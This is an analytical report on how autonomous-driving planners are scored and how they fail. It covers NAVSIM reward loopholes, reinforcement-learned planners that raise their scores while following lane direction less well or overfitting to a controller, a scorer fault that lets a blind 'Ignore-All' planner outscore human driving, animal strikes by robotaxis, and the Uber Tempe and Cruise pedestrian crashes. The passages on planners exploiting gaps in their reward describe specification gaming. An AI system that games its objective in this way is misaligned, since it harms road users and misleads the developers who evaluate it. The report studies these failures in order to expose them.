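ReCogDrive-2B, a smaller version of Li and colleagues' planner, got a better score while keeping to its lane less well and planning a much more crooked path. The larger 8B version changed in the same way, but less.

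The jitter is probably less serious than it looks, and it is easier to excuse than the loss of lane keeping. NAVSIM scores the motion of the simulated car, whose controller smooths a crooked plan. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the peak in the simulated motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. The comfort term rarely penalises the remaining jitter, because its limits are so loose that only 0.14% of all the evaluations failed it. A controller in a real car would also smooth the path, so a jittery plan would not necessarily make the ride jerky.

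*NoRD* (2026) describes a planner that does without the written reasoning many similar models train on. The planner also used the PDMS as its reward and improved on every measure in the table. Its progress term rose because more of its plans qualified for progress credit. NAVSIM gives no such credit when a car leaves the road or hits another road user, and the share of NoRD's plans that avoided both rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among those plans, progress stayed the same, and the planner drove a little slower overall.

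So a planner doesn't always drive worse when its score has a loophole. NoRD started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from learning strange ones, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Calling ReCogDrive's result specification gaming in the sense of OpenAI's boat would be a stretch. The boat gave up racing to collect points, whereas ReCogDrive got better at staying on the road and worse at direction compliance, which its reward left out. A wrong-way plan that gets full marks does meet the definition of a faulty objective, because the formula itself gives the bad manoeuvre a high score. But direction compliance fell only from 0.980 to 0.967, which looks more like a side effect of the omission than an exploit.

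### The gains that reversed

Zhu and colleagues then tested the planners in WorldEngine, a closed-loop simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves and has the planner make a new plan every half second. They used 288 four-second scenes from a set whose makers had picked scenes that another planner failed on. Other traffic still followed its recorded movements.

They ran every planner in two ways. In one, a simulated controller steered the car along each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, which they call playback, the simulator set the car to the exact position and speed that the plan gave for half a second later. The table also includes Qwen-Drive, another planner with reinforcement learning, and TOAD, which leaves a trained planner unchanged and searches for a higher-scoring path while driving. Each cell shows the PDMS before and after optimization.

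| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Optimization helped all five planners when they were run with a controller, but it made three of them much worse with playback. With playback, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 before reinforcement learning to 111 afterwards, while with a controller it fell from 66 to 27.

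The damage seems to come from repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues had Qwen-Drive carry out only its first plan, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by just 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But a new plan replaced each one before the car reached the slowdown, and usually set a higher speed for the same moment. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven revisions raised the speed, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning. In one of these runs, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road at a junction.

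A real car has a controller, tyres and a lot of mass, so the first column of the table is closer to what would happen on a street. Playback lets the simulated car change speed in ways no real car can. The reversals are therefore poor evidence that these planners would crash in practice. But they show that three of the planners learned something that works only with a particular kind of controller, which the NAVSIM score did not reveal.

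### A second version of the benchmark

NAVSIM's makers had warned from the start that a high PDMS doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of NAVSIM, which closes several of the loopholes. Penalties for driving the wrong way and running a red light now multiply the score, as the penalty for collisions does, and the score includes a term for lane keeping.

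It also tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Before the test, software uses the recording to produce images from places where the car might have ended up four seconds later, such as a metre to the left. The planner has to drive from those places too, and the score gives the most weight to those nearest to where its first plan led. In a comparison of 83 planners, this two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, against 70% for the best one-stage score.

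On this stricter test, ReCogDrive-2B's gain disappeared. Zhu and colleagues measured a score of 0.278 before reinforcement learning and 0.270 after it, a negligible difference. NoRD's score still rose, from 0.178 to 0.257.

Adding a rule to the score can also change what a planner does. When TOAD searched for a high PDMS, the candidate paths with the best predicted scores went the wrong way more often. A version of TOAD built for the new score, which counts direction, followed the lane direction slightly more often after searching than before. This is encouraging, but the two versions differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added rule.

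Researchers still use both versions, and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes each in its account of testing. Some now add a closed-loop test. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) takes planners trained only on NAVSIM and runs them in HUGSIM, a simulator in which other vehicles react to the car. *BLUE* (2026) combines NAVSIM with three CARLA benchmarks.

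### The blind planner that beat the human

The second version also has a forgiveness rule. If the recorded human broke one of the benchmark's rules in a scene, the planner isn't penalized for breaking it there. Cao and colleagues added this because a human may have good reason to break a rule, such as briefly entering the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle, and because the labels are sometimes wrong.

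Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found a software configuration in which this rule produced absurd results. They wrote a planner called Ignore-All, which drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users or the route. In the one-stage version of the new score, over all 12,146 test scenes, Ignore-All got 79.6 out of 100, while replayed human driving got 74.0.

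The trouble began with NAVSIM's speed calculation, which discards the speeds in a plan and works them out again from the positions by solving a set of linear equations. With the software versions that Wei and colleagues installed from the public instructions, the solver gave nonsensical speeds in almost every scene. In one case the correct starting speed was about 12.5 metres per second and the solver gave −491. The simulated car then drove off the map. In a sample of 32 scenes, Ignore-All's plans ended a median of 19.58 metres away, but the simulated drives ended a median of 5.13 kilometres away.

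By itself, this would have given every planner a score near zero, and somebody would have noticed. But the same calculation also placed the recorded human drive several kilometres off the road. Because the human appeared to have left the road too, the forgiveness rule cancelled the planners' failures. For Ignore-All, it turned failures into passes on 99.98% of the checks for staying on the road.

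As a result, the planners' scores differed mainly on collisions, progress and comfort. A car several kilometres off the map rarely hits anyone. Ignore-All failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes, compared with 10.7% for the human replay.

Wei and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing one part at a time. With the forgiveness rule switched off, both scores fell to 0.00. With the rule on and the speeds calculated directly from the positions, Ignore-All scored 13.3 and the human replay 88.9. They also tried two other solvers and a newer set of software libraries on 450 scenes, and the human replay scored higher each time, by anywhere from about 19 to 86 points. Because the gap varied so much, the repaired scores are better for showing the fault than for ranking planners.

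No planner learned to exploit any of this. Ignore-All is not trained, and the error was in the scorer. As in the case of the lorry with a stop sign painted on its tailgate, the system applied a sensible rule to false information, here that the human driver was several kilometres from the road. But if someone had used this installation to train a planner, the reward would have included almost no penalty for leaving the road.

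It isn't clear how many published results the fault affected. Papers rarely list the versions of their numerical libraries, and Wei and colleagues draw no conclusion about the official leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues' PDMS results appear unaffected, because recorded human driving scores about 0.946 in their tests, close to the original 0.948. Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run a blind planner through their scorer, which would make this kind of fault easy to catch. The same check had already proved useful on nuScenes, with AD-MLP.

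### From benchmark planners to cars on the road

The planners in these studies are far from ready to drive a robotaxi. Li and colleagues report a collision score of 98.2% for ReCogDrive, which means that at least 1.8% of its four-second plans ended in an at-fault collision, or at least one for every four minutes of test driving. The scenes are deliberately hard and the planner gets no new information during the four seconds, so the figure is a poor guide to how often such a car would crash on a street. But it shows that a planner can earn a high PDMS with a collision rate that no company could accept on the road. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong to present their score as evidence of "real-world viability".

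The results also don't show that any robotaxi has learned to ignore lane direction. Waymo's separate validation layer could block a wrong-way plan even if the planner's reward function had scored it highly. A company with cars on public roads also hears about wrong-way driving from passengers and police, regardless of its internal score.

The results are more relevant to how companies train and choose their software. Waymo's reward function may have similar gaps, but it is private. Zhu and colleagues could find the missing penalty for wrong-way driving only because NAVSIM's formula and the planners were public.

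## Animals on the road

In 2017 Volvo said that its system for detecting large animals and braking for them had trouble with kangaroos. Volvo had tested the system in Sweden, where drivers hit a moose about 20 times a day, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). In Australia the main problem is kangaroos, which are involved in about 20,000 crashes a year. When a kangaroo hopped, the system could no longer measure how far away it was.

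### Why hopping upset the distance estimate

The system used the ground as its reference point for distance, according to ITS International, a trade publication. In the simplest version of this method, software finds the animal's feet in the camera image and measures how far below the horizon they appear. The further away an animal is, the closer its feet are to the horizon. Feet in mid-air also appear closer to the horizon, so the software places a hopping animal too far away. For a camera at height $h$ above a flat road, an animal at distance $d$ with its feet at height $z$ appears to be at distance

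$$d' = d\,\frac{h}{h - z}.$$

If the camera is 1.4 metres up and a kangaroo 30 metres away lifts its feet half a metre, the software puts it at 46.7 metres. The rise takes about a third of a second, so the kangaroo seems to retreat at about 50 metres per second, then return just as fast. Volvo Australia's technical manager, David Pickett, described the same effect, saying the animal looked further away in flight and closer when it landed.

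The Drive points out that moose stay fairly level as they move, so tests with them did not reveal the flaw. The engineers had relied on an assumption that was true of every animal they tested the system on. Lidar would not have needed the assumption, because it measures distance directly.

When the research began, Volvo said it was confident that it could refine its technology to detect and avoid kangaroos, according to Autocar Professional's *Volvo Cars begins first ever Australian tests for kangaroo safety research*. It is unclear whether the company ever did. It later fitted lidar to the EX90, which reached Australia in 2024, but it has dropped lidar for 2026 and ended its contract with the supplier, as Smy reports for the Australian site CarExpert.

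Robotaxis have not yet encountered this problem in commercial service. *‘Like Victorian drivers’* (Mulcrone, 2026) describes Australia as a market Waymo hopes to enter, and the country's national law on driverless cars is not due until 2029, according to Tesla Mag's *160 millions de km en FSD* (2026). Tesla says that drivers in Australia and New Zealand have covered more than 160 million km with FSD (Supervised) and that cars using it have 40% fewer collisions. It did not explain in detail how it calculated the 40% or give a separate figure for animals.

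### The death of KitKat

KitKat was a nine-year-old tabby who lived at Randa's Market, a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco's Mission District. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car stopped outside to pick up passengers. Two witnesses told Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, that the cat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds and then walked under it.

The shop's security camera recorded much of what followed. Meg Brigman, a passer-by who had petted the cat earlier that evening, crouched by the front right tyre and tried to coax him out. He retreated towards the back of the car, according to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025). Brigman moved back a couple of feet, and within seconds the car pulled away. KitKat was heading for the pavement when a rear tyre ran over the back half of his body. He died soon afterwards at an emergency clinic.

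Waymo's first statement, three days later, said that a cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". The shop's video shows that the cat had been under the car for about 25 seconds, as Mission Local reported when it obtained the footage. Waymo later told The New York Times that it had watched the car's recording shortly after the death, and Waymo's description of it matched the shop's video. The company said it had left Brigman out of the first statement because it did not want to suggest that she was to blame.

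That explains why Waymo did not mention Brigman, but not why it used the word "darted". The cat did move under the car at about the time it pulled away, so Waymo may have been loosely describing his last few steps. But the statement gave the impression that the car had no time to react, when it had been standing still with the cat beneath it for nearly half a minute.

In response to the death, Jackie Fielder, a city supervisor, proposed a resolution asking California to let counties decide whether robotaxis may operate, KQED (2025) reported. The resolution failed, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026).

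### Remembering a hidden cat

Waymo confirmed to The New York Times that its cars have no sensors underneath, but said they have no blind spots around them. If so, the sensors should have had a clear view of KitKat while he sat in front of the car and no view of him after he walked under it. Waymo has not said whether its software detected him before he walked under the car.

A car with a complete view of its surroundings doesn't need a sensor underneath to work out that a cat is there, because a cat that went under the car and hasn't come out must still be there. Psychologists call this understanding object permanence. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that self-driving cars lack it because they "don't have a memory".

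Her claim is too broad. Tracking requires some memory, and trackers commonly keep a record of an object for a short time after something hides it. This case depends on how long the software keeps that record and whether it can place an object beneath the car.

Suppose the sensors detect a cat going under the car, and each second there is a 2% chance that it leaves without their noticing. After 25 seconds without a sighting, the probability that it is still there is

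$$0.98^{25} \approx 0.60.$$

Unlike the first program, a tracker that deletes any object it has not detected for two seconds would treat the same space as empty and give the car no reason to wait, even though both programs receive identical sensor data.

With a longer memory, a car may block a bus lane for no reason if its software misclassifies a blowing leaf as a cat and never detects it coming out from underneath. Remote assistance could help. A remote operator could not see under the car through its cameras, but could replay the last half-minute of video to check what went under. The software would first have to detect that something might be there and request help.

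The other clue was Brigman, who was crouching in front of the car and looking underneath it. Many human drivers would have wondered why. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting how a passer-by will move. He thought the car probably could not work out that her behaviour might signal a problem. Waymo said that the car pulled away once she was out of its path. This fits his explanation, because it suggests that the software treated her only as somebody it must not hit.

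She also had no quick way to stop the car. If there had been a driver at the wheel, she could have knocked on the window. People outside a Waymo car can scan a code on its body, which leads to a web page with contact details.

It is unclear whether a human driver would have killed KitKat. Waymo points out that human drivers can't see under their cars either. A driver looking at a phone could easily have missed the cat, but Brigman believes that a driver who noticed her would have stopped to ask what was wrong. I would give her point more weight than whether a driver could have seen the cat, because Brigman was much easier to see.

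Two of the four causes of failure fit this case. The software either never recognised the cat or lost track of him, and it apparently had no suitable response to a person looking under the car. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1269* lists the death under "lack of capability or robustness", although that label was generated by software. Nothing published suggests specification gaming. The shop's owner and Brigman both want sensors under the cars. These would detect a hidden cat, but the software would still need a suitable response to a person looking underneath.

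### Two dogs and a duck

Weeks after KitKat's death, another Waymo car in San Francisco hit a small, unleashed dog. Waymo said the car had "made contact" with the dog, and later confirmed that the dog had died. *Koppla husdjuren*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, says that the dog had severe hip injuries and that its owners had it put down because they could not afford treatment, estimated at 300,000 kronor (roughly $30,000). Waymo explained both deaths by saying that the animals had appeared suddenly and from difficult angles. This is more plausible for the dog than for KitKat, but too little detail about the dog's case is public to check it.

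In Austin in September 2025, a Tesla Model Y in the company's robotaxi service hit a dog that ran into the road. The dog ran off, apparently unhurt. This account comes from Tesla's report to NHTSA, as described by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026).

On 31 March 2026, a car belonging to Avride, a self-driving company, killed the third animal, a mother duck, near a park lake in Austin's Mueller neighbourhood. The car was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel who could take over, according to The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over and killed a duck*. A resident, Lewis Pierce, wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" and that the person inside didn't stop either.

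Pierce also said that the car had run a stop sign moments earlier. Landymore (2026) reports in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* that Avride denied this, citing the car's data. The company replayed the scene several times in simulation and stopped its cars from using certain streets around the lake.

Avride has not said publicly whether its software missed the duck or detected it and drove on. A missed detection would call for a better detector, while a decision to drive on would call for a different rule or a higher penalty. Closing the streets protects the remaining ducks in either case, but only by shrinking the operational design domain, so ducks on other streets are no safer than before.

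### Grey kittens on grey tarmac

Tesla has limited where and when its cars operate for a similar reason. On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that its Austin robotaxis would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He said the main problem Tesla was working on was avoiding running over pets that its cars struggle to pick out after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". The new hours still ended earlier than those at launch in June 2025, when the service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to Potter in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

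A camera can pick out a kitten only if it differs from the road in colour or brightness, and at night it may differ little in either. Musk argues that cameras can see very well in the dark "when the AI is doing the photon count". He seems to mean that the software should use the sensor's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes.

The physics partly supports him. Suppose that in one exposure each pixel collects 100 photons from tarmac and 120 from a slightly paler kitten. Photon counts vary randomly by about their square root, here 10, so a single pixel is weak evidence. If the kitten covers 100 pixels, averaging them reduces the random variation to about 1, so the difference of 20 stands out. With a tenth of the light, the difference is still about six times the random variation.

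Some oil stains, patches and shadows on tarmac also differ in brightness from their surroundings by 20%. Even software that measures this difference perfectly must still distinguish a kitten from a stain. Lidar has an advantage here because a kitten, unlike a stain, stands up from the road.

Waymo's latest cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Digital Trends, and they run 24 hours a day. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar "a fool's errand". Tesla's shorter operating hours are fairly strong evidence that its cameras were not yet good enough for night driving by the company's own standards, though they may improve. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's cameras perform in poor visibility.

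Another option is a camera that detects heat, since a warm animal shows up against cooler ground whatever the colour of its fur. *Animal Warning System That May Save Lives Begins Trial on Australian Highway* (Vázquez, 2026) describes a trial on a 300-metre stretch of road south of Canberra. Heat-sensing and ordinary cameras film the roadside, and when software detects a kangaroo, deer or wombat, a sign lights up to warn drivers. Putting detectors beside the road instead of in the car makes sense where animals are known to cross, but not on every street where a cat might run out.

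Later in October, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*). KitKat's death is a poor argument for Tesla's approach. He was under the car, where neither lidar nor Tesla's cameras would have helped without some memory of where he went. He also died at about 11:40 p.m., when Tesla's Austin service would have been closed, even with its extended hours.

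### Detecting an object without naming it

A detector that only recognises categories from its training data can miss anything unfamiliar, and animals come in many shapes. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the software first check whether something is taking up space on the road. Digital Trends similarly says of pets that recognising what an animal looks like is not enough, and that the car has to detect that something is in the way.

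With lidar, the software first estimates the surface of the road and sets aside the points that lie on it. It groups any points left above the surface into obstacles. If an obstacle fits no category, the software can label it "unknown", and the planner can still use its position and size to avoid it.

How well lidar detects a small animal depends on how many laser pulses hit the animal. If a lidar sends out pulses 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically, then at 30 metres they are about 5 centimetres apart horizontally and 10 centimetres apart vertically. About seven would hit a kitten that is 25 centimetres long and 15 centimetres tall, seen from the side. At 60 metres, fewer than two would.

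At 30 miles an hour, a car that brakes hard stops in 15 metres, so seven pulses at 30 metres may be enough. At 56 miles an hour it needs 52 metres, where this lidar would get only two or three returns from the kitten in each sweep. A sensor good enough for small animals in town may therefore be inadequate on a fast road.

Because a few stray points could also come from rain or exhaust, the software combines evidence over time. One common method divides the space around the car into small cells and keeps a probability that each is occupied. Each new reading multiplies the odds:

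$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{occupied})}{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{empty})}.$$

Suppose a cell starts with a 1% chance of being occupied, each reading is five times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty, and the errors are independent. The probability that the cell is occupied is 56% after three such readings and 97% after five. At ten readings a second, waiting for the fifth reading instead of the third takes an extra fifth of a second, in which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 2.7 metres.

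Lowering the threshold makes the car brake for steam and raindrops, but raising it delays braking for a real kitten. A network can build the same kind of map from camera images by estimating which cells are occupied, but it still has to get the shape from those images, so a grey animal on a grey road remains hard to detect.

Detecting an object also doesn't establish how important it is to avoid it. A kitten and a crumpled paper bag may fill the same few cells, but the bag will not run, and driving over it does no harm. So the software still needs at least a guess at the object's category to decide how hard to brake.

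### How hard to brake for a cat

Avoiding a collision with a large animal usually protects both the passengers and the animal, so a car should brake for a moose even if its designer doesn't care about the moose's welfare. The World Economic Forum says that crashes involving animals kill about 200 people a year in the United States.

Hitting a cat or a duck poses little danger to the people in the car, so the designer has to decide how much risk to people is acceptable to save the animal. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour might brake at 6 metres per second squared for a cat, with another car one second behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 20 miles an hour. If the second car is two seconds behind instead, it stops with almost 7 metres to spare.

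A self-driving car has sensors facing backwards, so it could brake fully when the road behind is clear and more gently when somebody is close. At half the braking force, the driver one second behind has room to stop, but the first car needs 30 metres to stop instead of 15, and the cat may be closer than that. Swerving is harder to justify, because it can put the car in the path of a cyclist or an oncoming lorry. A sensible rule would allow the car to swerve only into space that its sensors show is clear and likely to stay clear.

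A planner that scores trajectories needs a penalty for hitting an animal, and leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero. Waymo's recall filing on the Phoenix utility pole crash mentioned a "damage score" for objects. If a score like that counted only damage to the car and harm to people, hitting a cat would score about as low as hitting an empty carton. Waymo has not said how its software scores collisions with animals.

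Suppose a designer values a pet at $30,000, about the estimated cost of treating the San Francisco dog, and uses $11.6 million as the value of a statistical life. A manoeuvre certain to save the pet would then be justified only if it added less than a 1 in 387 chance of killing somebody. That limit is far too generous to use alone because it ignores injuries and damage, and many people would object to weighing a dog's life against a person's at all. The designer could instead program the planner to protect animals only when doing so adds no meaningful risk to people.

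KitKat's death did not involve this dilemma, because the car was stationary and waiting would have endangered nobody. Suppose a minute's delay costs the passengers $1 of their time and lets a cat whose life is valued at $30,000 leave safely. Waiting is then worthwhile even if the chance that a cat is there is only 1 in 30,000. Almost any value above zero for the cat's life would have kept the car stopped, as long as the software continued to assign some probability to the cat being underneath.

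### Counting animal strikes

Public figures don't show whether robotaxis hit animals more or less often than human drivers do. Companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. Tesla's report about the dog in Austin shows that the federal data can include animal strikes, but companies may not have to report every one.

The Machine Record probably links the duck's death to the wrong federal report. The report, which Avride filed for a crash in Austin, describes a crash with a passenger car that caused property damage. The Machine Record dates it to April, but the duck died on March 31. The duck's death may therefore not be in the federal data at all.

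The data on human drivers is no better. The New York Times reports that they kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, but this is a count, not a rate. Comparing it with Waymo's record would require the miles driven by both and equally complete counts of the animals killed. A person who runs over a cat at night may tell nobody, while a robotaxi records the collision on several cameras and the incident may make the national news.

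Uncertainty in the count can change the answer. Suppose human drivers cover a billion miles a year in the city and Waymo's cars cover 10 million. At the same rate per mile, Waymo's cars would kill two animals if humans kill 200, and nine if humans kill 900. Both human totals fit the word "hundreds", so two known Waymo deaths could be about average or much better than average. Unreported deaths on either side would also shift the comparison. In the remarks that Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026) reproduces, Musk claims that Waymo's cars "run over a lot of pets" but gives neither a count nor a mileage.

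## Two pedestrian crashes: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Two pedestrian crashes are much better documented than KitKat's death because investigators obtained the cars' data. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, badly injuring her.

### What the software detected in Tempe

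At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue when the Uber car hit her. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The road was dry and lit, and the speed limit was 45 mph.

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States. The NTSB found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was 107 metres ahead, and that the software tracked her from then on but never identified her as a pedestrian.

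| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
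| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the car sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | The safety driver takes the steering wheel |

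The car was losing speed before the alarm only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### Why each new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and assumed the object would stay where it was.

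Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. A single position doesn't give a speed. Two positions $x_1$ and $x_2$, measured a second apart, are enough for a simple prediction of where somebody will be $t$ seconds later:

$$x(t) = x_2 + (x_2 - x_1)\,t.$$

The lidar first detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before the impact, so software that kept her past positions would have recorded one second of her movement by 4.2 seconds before the impact. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would cross another 5.9 metres of road before the car arrived. The lanes were 4.1 metres wide, so a prediction based on her movement would have placed her in the car's lane while there was still time to brake gently.

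The wrong labels led to wrong predictions even when they lasted. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had labeled the pedestrian a "vehicle" for long enough to have a short history of her movement, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles do.

The software also had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from the person's movement, but only if it kept identifying the person as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB says the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the software could recognise pedestrians but did not predict that they would cross there. The missing goal therefore doesn't fully explain why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a car.

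Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there, but it had not prepared its software for this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The drivers' training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Beside the crash site, brickwork on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs directed people to the crosswalk.

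### A one-second delay before hard braking

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, a feature called action suppression. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the safety driver had a chance to take over.

An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. If the hazard remained after a second, the software checked whether braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked up to the limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

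From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. To stop in that distance from 19.3 metres per second, it needed to decelerate at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22.2} \approx 8.4 \text{ metres per second squared.}$$

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on the road in Tempe, but Uber had limited the software to 7 m/s². Under that limit, the crash was already unavoidable.

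Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left. A rough calculation gives an impact speed of more than 30 mph even if the car had started braking at once, or a little over 20 mph with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash. The limit on how quickly braking could build up therefore probably mattered at least as much as the better-known one-second delay.

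Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it worried about false alarms, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. An unfinished system sometimes detects a hazard that isn't there, and braking or swerving hard for it can cause a crash. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these rear-end collisions, but they show why a developer would worry about it.

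### The driver and Volvo's own brakes

Uber relied on the safety driver for emergencies that the software would not handle, but the software didn't warn her when the one-second delay began. The alarm sounded when the delay ended, a fifth of a second before impact, which was too late for anyone to react.

The safety driver in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

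The NTSB also held Uber responsible for letting this happen. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two employees. Uber then removed the second, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the remaining driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer. This driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. A driver with that experience is therefore a weak safeguard against a failure that leaves a second or two to act.

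The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and could have interfered with them, and the brakes were not able to prioritize between conflicting commands from two systems.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, without having to stop. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided stronger evidence by driving a real XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

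Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Testing resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. By then Uber had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber's new software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked at once in an emergency. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in 2020.

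### The collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, at about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody in it was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both moved off when the light turned green. A woman then started across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

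Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what the company had told regulators. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combines the two reports into one timeline. He recommends assuming that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light, which makes the failings they describe more credible.

The software had been tracking the woman for over half a minute. It predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. About a second after the first impact, the software stopped tracking her steadily, and from then on it recognised her only intermittently.

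The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the collision. Exponent found that the car would have missed her completely if it had started to brake at that moment. The car sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. It braked because its software detected an unidentified object in its lane and treated it as a possible person. The software could therefore respond to an object without identifying it, but it did so too late to prevent the collision.

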